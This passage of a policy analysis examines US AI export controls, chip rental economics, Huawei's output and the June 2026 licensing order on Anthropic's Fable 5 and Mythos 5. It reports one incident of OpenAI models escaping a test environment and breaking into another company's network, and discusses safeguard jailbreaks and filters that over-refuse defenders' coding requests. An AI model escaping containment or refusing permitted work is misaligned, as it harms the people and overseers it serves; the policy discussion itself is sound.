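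- Staff, repairs and insurance cost $6 million, assuming $1.5 million a year. With the electricity, that is roughly double the rate implied by Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which gives $0.9 billion a year for running a one-gigawatt site. Small sites probably cost more per chip.
- The rest of the servers and the network cost $11 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt of server power, or $38 million here, of which the chips are $27 million.
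- The building, power supply and cooling equipment cost $18 million, from the same source's $14 billion per gigawatt. This charges the full amount to the four years, although a building lasts much longer.

The rental price is harder to establish. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a median advertised price of $4.61 per hour for an H200 in November, with offers from $2.09 to $13.78. Customers often pay less than advertised. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour in a week when the median advertised price was $3.53. The same discount would bring the H200 median down to $3.58. H200 rents have also risen 160 per cent since January, according to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

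| Average rent per chip-hour | Where the figure comes from | Rent over four years | Left after $40m of costs | Compared with a $27m sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.61 | Median advertised price, November 2026 | $113m | $73m | $46m more |
| $3.58 | The same, less the usual discount | $88m | $48m | $21m more |
| $2.39 | The discounted price, falling steadily to zero over six years | $59m | $19m | $8m less |
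| $1.77 | The advertised price before a 160 per cent rise | $43m | $3m | $24m less |

Renting earns more than selling as long as the rent averages more than about $2.73 an hour. At today's prices it earns much more, even after interest. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, the $48 million in the second row is worth about $35 million up front. But chips normally lose value as they age, and if rents fell from here as they usually do, selling would earn more. The income premise is therefore true in a shortage and doubtful otherwise. The comparison also slightly favours renting, because the $27,000 price dates from around the start of the year, when rents were much lower, and a seller could probably charge more now.

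The extra money goes to the cloud companies. Nvidia gets its $27 million either way, but it loses the sale if a foreign customer is willing to buy chips and unwilling to rent them from an American company.

### Whether a renter can train a rival

Renting out chips carries the risk that a customer will train a competitor to the best American models and keep the weights. Heim and Egan argue that nobody could do this unnoticed. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations in 60 days needs at least 48,000 H100s and costs at least $350 million. At Sarı's November price for the H100, it would still cost about $275 million. A customer has to negotiate an order of that size with the cloud company, which often designs the cluster.

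The cloud company could also distinguish training from other work without reading the customer's data. Training needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, keeps most of its traffic inside the cluster and tends to show regular pulses as the chips share their updates. A cluster that answers users sends a steady flow of replies to many outside addresses and may be less busy at night. Heim and Egan propose that the company set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the limit, and end access at the limit if the customer hasn't passed the checks.

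A cloud provider can notice a rival training a model on its chips without being required to stop it. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 B200 chips with a Japanese cloud provider, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. The deal was legal, and nobody hid it. Run as one cluster at 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about 86 days.

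The contracts also weaken RAND's point about renewals. According to the same Carnegie article, Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in new South-East Asian data centres for five to seven years. That is longer than the three or four years a buyer keeps its chips before replacing them. The landlord could still cut the Chinese customers off early, but only by breaking a contract.

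China's total computing power matters as well as the size of its largest cluster. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) projects that China will own less than 5 per cent as much computing power as America in 2026, and calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could add more than 60 per cent to China's total. A 60 per cent increase would still leave China below 8 per cent of the American figure, but it would be a very large gain for Chinese developers. Some analysts think the US government should care most about keeping America's total ahead (for example, AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, 2026). By that measure, a rented chip counts the same as a sold one while the lease lasts.

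Heim and Egan foresaw some of the evasion. A customer can split its work among several providers or hide behind a shell company, as money launderers do with banks, so they suggested that providers identify the real owners and compare large accounts without revealing their customer lists to each other. Their limit of 10^26 operations is now too high to catch many leading models, and President Trump revoked the executive order they were building on in January 2025. Abroad, the November 2026 rule does much of what they wanted, with a far lower limit. Tencent's 15,000 chips come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the amount a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The rule sets no limit in the United States, where Egan and Heim would put most of the chips.

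The objection therefore holds for renting as cloud companies have practised it, but mostly fails if they have to enforce a cap on each customer. It hardly applies to the API, because API customers can't run their own training on the supplier's chips. A government that accepted this argument would rent small clusters to customers it had checked, and offer companies it regards as rivals API access or nothing.

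## The case for exporting American chips, models and services together

Supporters of full-stack export, which means selling chips, data centres, models and applications as one package, think a country gains more control by selling its AI than by withholding it. A foreign government that runs its hospitals and tax system on American technology will find it expensive to leave, and will need American chips, updates and engineers for as long as it stays. Supporters expect that if Washington refuses the sale, the same government will buy its chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, run Chinese models on them, and end up depending on Beijing.

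Exporting American chips, models and services together became US policy in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan and the president signed Executive Order 14320. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to get American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted around the world. Its stated reasons are to strengthen ties with allies and maintain American dominance in technology. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who have both advised Trump on AI, measure who is winning the AI race by market share.

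Market share gives the supplier control because the buyer will need new chips in a few years. BIS relies on this when it makes foreign data centres check their tenants, and it would have much less influence over an operator that bought from Huawei. But when a government uses this power often, it gives buyers a reason to look for another supplier.

### What the American AI Exports Program has approved

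The Action Plan called for the Commerce Department to collect proposals from groups of companies and for several federal agencies to help close the deals, according to a passage quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, a guide from the think tank IAPS. The result is the American AI Exports Program. On 1 April 2026 the department invited these groups, which it calls consortia, to propose packages with five layers: AI hardware, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education.

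According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead the consortium, no Chinese-controlled company can join, and the package must exclude Chinese technology from every key layer. The company that owns the model, or that adapts an open-weight one for the package, must be at least 51 per cent American-owned. Applicants must also name a target country and the foreign competitors there. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* adds that the Commerce Department prefers markets where American involvement could steer a buyer away from Chinese technology.

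The department received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November it named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports.

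American diplomats will now offer foreign governments a "menu" of the 33 packages (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The companies get faster reviews of their export licences, introductions to foreign officials, and priority when they seek federal financing, but a foreign buyer still has to choose their package. On 30 November the department also began taking applications for single deals that don't include all five layers.

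It's unclear how much business the programme will add. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) complained in June that the programme risked approving deals the industry would pursue anyway. The choice of Salesforce, a business software company, fits that complaint, because it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Federal loans could make a real difference to poorer countries that can't pay for a data centre up front. Faster licensing could also help, but Mondaq mentions reports of licensing backlogs and staff departures at the Commerce Department, so part of the benefit is relief from the department's own delays.

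The packages also differ in what leaves the United States. Salesforce is offering AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, on a cloud service that Stan describes as running on US infrastructure. A ministry that signs up would probably get software over a network and no chips, which is close to API access. Qatar, however, is getting hardware. In late November the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips there (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

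In the same week that it named the consortia, the department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. American and Chinese suppliers might compete in all five. American-owned buyers are exempt, so the policy still supports exports but favours American ownership of the equipment.

### Why AI chips are a poor match for 5G

Supporters often point to 5G mobile networks. Huawei sold network equipment at low prices in many countries during the 2010s, and American officials then spent years persuading allies to take it out. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks and gave operators until the end of 2027 to do it. Supporters conclude that the United States should get its AI into other countries first.

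Huawei's customers found it hard to leave because the equipment and the software came together. A Huawei base station runs Huawei's software, and the operator gets its upgrades and repairs from Huawei. An operator that changes supplier has to send engineers up masts all over the country to replace the equipment.

An AI chip doesn't tie its owner to anybody's model in this way. The tax office with 24 H200s could switch from an American open-weight model to the Chinese Kimi K3, which would just fit on its chips. The download would take a little over six hours at one gigabit per second, and testing might take a few days, but the office wouldn't have to replace any equipment. Hiscott's count of Chinese models trained on American hardware also showed that the hardware doesn't make people use American models.

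The chips do create some dependence on Nvidia. Programmers have long written AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to a Huawei chip takes work. This dependence may be weakening. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* ("Head of Huawei"), HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, says developers rely on CUDA much less than they did two years ago, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's chips easier to use. HiSilicon has an obvious interest in making its claim. Leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for most of their training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

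Customers may therefore keep buying Nvidia's chips without using OpenAI's or Google's models. Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan in the White House and supports exporting the stack, has warned that data centres built with American subsidies could end up running Chinese models. A government that has just spent its budget on hardware might well choose Chinese models because they are free to download.

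The programme's ban on Chinese technology deals with only part of this problem. It applies to the package that the consortium proposes, but a buyer who owns the servers can install something else later. A contract could forbid that, but somebody would have to check, and the buyer probably wants its own data centre partly so that foreigners can't look inside. If an American company keeps and operates the servers, it can decide which models they run. The buyer then gets the service that supporters of API access wanted to sell it, instead of its own data centre.

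Dependence is probably strongest in the applications. If a health ministry connected an American company's agents to its patient records, appointments and billing, leaving would mean moving the data, rebuilding the connections and retraining thousands of staff. That is much closer to the 5G case than owning a rack of chips is. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, Ball's own article on the order, says that people inside and outside government disagreed from the start about what "the stack" meant. If it mainly means applications, American companies can win the market share without letting many chips or any closed weights out of their control.

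### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

The warning about losing customers to China depends on Huawei having chips to sell them. Hiscott's figure of 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025 has held up well against Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 and a Chinese count of 812,000 reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Output has grown quickly since then, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million.

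Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, and they are much more powerful. Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting their output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, using the same TPP ratings as the export rules.

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average H100 equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |

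Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The top of Epoch AI's range is only 6 per cent, and the real gap may be wider because Nvidia's software gets more work out of each chip.

The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in, and thinks the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

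Huawei also has to serve China first. Chinese buyers took about 4 million AI chips from all suppliers in 2025. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company couldn't meet demand at home and had no plan to expand fully abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), though it sells small quantities to some countries where demand is particularly strong. But another chairman, Wang Tao, spoke that month of offering the world "a new option", and The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring Malaysia and Egypt.

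The "tens of billions" in the Qatar agreement means at least $20 billion, which would buy 500,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Epoch AI's figure of roughly $40,000 each. A B300 is worth about 3.4 H100s by total processing performance, so the order would equal about 1.7 million H100s. Huawei would need nearly two years to match that at its 2026 production rate, even if it sold nothing in China.

Huawei could still fill a small order. If Egypt wanted 5,000 chips for a national data centre, they would take up 0.3 per cent of Huawei's production this year, and the company might sell them at a loss to win a government customer. Its price could also be competitive for running models, rather than training them. How fast a chip reads its memory often limits how fast a model can write an answer, and Epoch AI's rough prices suggest that the Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar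 as the B300. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of that chip in 2026, and DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 at one site in Inner Mongolia.

If Washington refused to sell chips abroad, Huawei would not take over the market in the next few years, though American companies could lose some small or politically important customers. Anyone can already download Chinese models, so refusing to sell chips would not make them more available. Selling chips would give people more machines to run them on.

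Nvidia's position also weakens the claim that refused sales are lost sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut the company's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said total revenue wouldn't suffer because other customers were waiting. While chips are in short supply, a chip not sold to Malaysia goes to another buyer, and many of those buyers are American.

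### The H200 in China

The clearest test of this argument so far has been in China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25 per cent cut and the chips passing through the United States for inspection. BIS relaxed its licence policy for these chips in January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped the sales would slow China's push to develop its own chips, while Washington withheld the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations.

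Nvidia planned to begin shipping H200 chips to China by mid-February, starting with 40,000 to 80,000, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But Beijing had not approved any purchases, and one proposal there would have made companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with every H200. Nvidia delivered almost no chips for months. Small shipments began in its second financial quarter, which ended in July, and brought in less than 1 per cent of its data centre revenue.

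Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* puts this at about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. On 17 November Kress announced, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped the shipments (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

Nobody has published a count of the chips that reached Chinese data centres, but the number delivered through official channels is probably between 30,000 and 130,000. At $27,000 each, the price Chinese companies were paying around the start of the year, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000.

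The same article says that about 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported selling in its best quarter. The figures may differ because Nvidia doesn't count a chip as sold until the customer takes it, or because the article's two anonymous sources overstated the number. If the sources were right, Beijing was holding back two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will make in 2026.

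China's chip programme sped up over the same months. In December 2025 the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. It later raised its forecast to nearly 90 per cent and predicted that shipments of Chinese chips would grow by more than 83 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei also moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter.

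These figures show that Beijing could keep H200s from arriving in large numbers. They don't show that large sales would have failed to slow Chinese chipmakers. Washington had banned a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, earlier in 2025, and ServerNews reports that Chinese officials responded by pushing companies towards Chinese suppliers before the H200 became available. Xu argues that Huawei's chips, though slower than imported ones, are certain to arrive.

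Chinese companies were more willing than their government to depend on Nvidia. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price, CNA reports. Nvidia's chips do attract the engineers who use them, as supporters of exports argue, but in China the government overruled those engineers.

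Most governments have less reason to do that. Malaysia and Egypt have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect, so American chipmakers have a better chance of keeping customers there than in China.

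## The case for licensing foreign access to the strongest models

Keeping chips and weights at home makes it hard for a foreign customer to train a rival model or copy an existing one, but it doesn't stop a customer from doing harm just by asking the model questions. Some American officials therefore think foreigners should need a government licence to use the strongest models through an API. The Commerce Department required such a licence for two Anthropic models for eighteen days in June 2026, and most of the evidence on how the policy would work comes from that episode.

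### Harm that leaves through the answers

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider take over the computer running the program. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Attackers particularly value "zero-days", vulnerabilities that the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

Strong models can find vulnerabilities and write exploits. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its Mythos 5 model did this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If a foreign intelligence service had an account with a model like that, and no filter stopped it, it could submit the code of a program that controls power stations and receive a working exploit. Even if the supplier closed the account the next morning and the weights never left the country, the service would still have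 the exploit.

An API supplier can watch its customers and cut them off, which is adequate protection when the model is writing a tax office's letters, because one more answer does little damage. It is weaker protection against someone seeking an exploit, because one answer may be all the attacker needs.

Supporters of a licence can give three reasons not to rely on the developer's own filtering of requests and answers. Filters fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round its safeguards. A developer also loses money every day its model is off the market, which gives it a reason to keep selling access. And a government may know things a developer doesn't, such as which government systems are still vulnerable. In June, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official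 said Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus "is hardened", perhaps within weeks.

Giving defenders time to repair their systems seems the best of these reasons, because it requires only a short delay. Defenders can use the same model as attackers, so if they get it a month earlier, they can fix many of the vulnerabilities before attackers look for them.

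But a delay helps only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere, and the open Chinese models are only months behind. Nationality is also a rough guide to danger, since a licence for foreigners does nothing to stop American criminals. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. Licensing would not have prevented this, because no customer had asked the models to do it.

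### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyber misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,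 Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. Legally this was a restriction on foreigners, but Transformer argues that the government wanted the model off the market altogether and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it.

Lutnick didn't explain his concern in the letter. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, defending the government, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work, and that before turning to export controls, officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow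 and revealed only minor weaknesses. It tested other models on the same problems and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, did equally well.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on the public evidence, although it was judging its own product and the government may hold evidence it hasn't released. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

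The order also hurt people who defend computer systems. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the order and commit to a new process for judging AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later he announced in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that BIS had withdrawn the controls on both models. Anthropic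 restored access on 1 July.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. When the legal controls ended, the other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but they still had to wait while Anthropic worked with the government on which of them should get it.

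R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The events of June suggest a narrower lesson. Anthropic could easily switch the model off the same evening because it ran on machines under the company's control, but it could not block only foreigners at short notice.

Critics also say the order damaged the market it was meant to protect. Five Democratic senators warned in August that customers who fear another shutdown will turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) recounts that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised it as available without borders. Z.ai must have been working on the model for months, so the order helped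 it market the model but did not prompt its development. Foreign governments also reconsidered their dependence on American AI.

### The legal grounds, and whether an API call is an export

One of the two export law provisions Lutnick cited, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, objects that the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and that Lutnick never identified an item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. If the models themselves were the controlled technology, this was the first such control, since the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights.

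The process was also in doubt. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later answered that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true of the letters in general, but it doesn't obviously settle what section 4817 requires.

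The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some basis for finding such a risk, but objects to the breadth of the order, which covered a dentist in Toronto as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow. The order still let Anthropic serve Americans, so the officer could get access by posing as one online. This weakens the government's possible reply that a narrower order would let him get access by posing as a Canadian.

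Both provisions apply only if there is an export, and on that point the order contradicted BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. Under the deemed-export rule, the government would have to show that Anthropic "releases" technology to a foreigner by answering a question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. A 2016 BIS rule excludes "theoretical or potential access" to technology, and a Fable user never sees the model's weights, code or design.

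One argument for the government is that a customer can distil the model from its answers, so access eventually amounts to release. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which people can hardly read. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. It would be odd if the possibility of laborious copying made an API call an export when it doesn't make sharing object code one.

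Rozenshtein offers the government a better theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law already covers software for conducting cyberattacks and the information necessary to develop or use it. An answer containing such information plainly reaches the user, so the information has clearly been released. This theory also fits the danger more closely than one based on access.

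However, it supports a much narrower order. A developer whose filters reliably blocked attack code could comply with that order and still help foreigners with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. A ban on all foreign use would be justified only if the filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But Congress has barred using that Act to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

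No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Fable 5 was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and asked the judge to set it aside. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce withdrew the controls. BIS could send a similar letter at any time, and the developer that received it would have no ruling to rely on.

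### Foreign staff at American labs

The order affected employees because of the deemed-export rule. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa counts as a foreign person, so she needed a licence to use the model she may have helped build. Rozenshtein points out that the order could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He thinks controls on weights would create the same difficulty, since some employees work with the weights directly.

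Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in concluding that such a ban locks out most of the leading labs' own engineers. They put the foreign-born share of the labs' technical staff as high as 70 per cent, but many of them have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule treats as Americans. The share who need a licence must be smaller, though it could still be large enough to disrupt a research team.

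The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of its approved partners, but only for Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in force for four more days. During that time, a foreign engineer at Anthropic was formally allowed to use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

A longer ban would probably do more harm by making it harder to hire researchers. A researcher choosing between jobs in San Francisco and London will care whether the US government can suddenly shut her out of her own project by letter. A licensing law could avoid much of this harm by exempting employees whom the developer has vetted, as the second letter did.

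### GPT-5.6 and release by approved list

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, but only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had previewed the model to officials, limited the release at their request and given them the partners' names. It called this a short-term step toward wider release in the following weeks.

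Nobody publicly reported an export order in this case. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after the government had shown Anthropic what it could do without a company's agreement. The restriction avoided the nationality problem because it applied to Americans too, so an American hospital left off the list had the same access as a French one.

This design is better than the June order in one respect, because it restricts access to the model by whether somebody has checked the user, which has more to do with danger than nationality does. But the partners were chosen privately, and a company left out had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to. The design also favours large customers that officials already know.

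### Different versions for different countries

One proposed refinement to licensing would let a developer sell access everywhere but offer different versions of a model in different countries. The versions would share the same weights but have different safeguards, much as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

A license could set how strictly a model filters requests from each country. Anthropic says its filters allow requests that look clearly safe and block clearly harmful ones, such as a request for a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as a search for security flaws that could help either a defender or an attacker, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. When the filters block a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A developer could set a narrow margin for customers in Japan and allow searches for flaws there,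 while keeping the full restrictions for customers in a country that Washington trusts less. The government would approve a setting for each group of countries, roughly as the AI Diffusion Rule set chip limits for three groups.

Licensing is attractive because most people would hardly notice it. If the Commerce Department had been able to ask for tighter settings abroad in June, a foreign tax office could have kept drafting letters without interruption.

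Stricter filters wrongly block more honest users with technical jobs. Suppose customers in one country send 10 million coding and security requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers. A loose filter stops 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. A strict one stops 99 per cent and wrongly blocks 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

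| | Attack requests that get through | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Strict filter | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

The strict filter stops nine more attack requests a day than the loose filter, but it also blocks about 900,000 more honest ones. That could be worth it if one exploit can shut down a power grid, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model or open an account in a country with the loose filter.

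Refusals can hurt defenders too. The senators' letter says that the company whose network the OpenAI models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. A bank in a country with the strict version would have that problem every time it tried to test its own systems.

A developer also has to know which country a user is in or which nationality they hold. A billing address is a fair guide to location, but establishing nationality requires documents. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to another law firm's article on Mondaq. However, many people reach a model through another company's product. Anthropic might see only Legion's account and not the employee in Canada who typed the question, so Legion would have to do the checking, as data centres abroad must now check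 their tenants.

Vetting particular users avoids some of this. When Anthropic released upgraded models in September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer learns more from a Lisbon bank's proof that it defends a payment network than from the bank's nationality. But each customer takes work to vet carefully, so vetting suits a few thousand organisations better than hundreds of millions of users. Developers could combine the two methods by offering a cautious version to the public everywhere and a fuller one to vetted defenders in any country that Washington doesn't treat as hostile.

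### What a developer faces in December 2026

There is no standing rule on API access, and the main review process is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Officials look mainly at the models' cyber abilities and can help choose trusted partners for early access. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence.

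Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they skip the voluntary review. Skipping it therefore risks a letter like Anthropic's. Taking part doesn't rule out a letter, since Anthropic got one even though it had worked with the government before launching Fable 5.

The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but hadn't published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. The large companies had seen it, but open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent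 advantage*. A coalition of groups from left and right wanted it made public.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed an AI accord with the administration. They met officials on 3 December and agreed that by the end of the month they would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have a committee of independent directors review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these milestones deals with foreign customers.

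Congress could replace the letters with a law, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add audits and more reporting of safety incidents, but its summary mentions no licence for foreign access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, its temporary category for newly sensitive items, once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it. Every developer could then see the threshold in advance.

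The five senators want a public framework in law. In their letter, they asked the administration what notice an affected company gets, whether it can submit technical evidence, and how it can appeal. Those protections would have helped Anthropic in June, but a foreign customer that lost access would still have to rely on the developer to argue its case.

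## The case for national ownership, and what dependence costs

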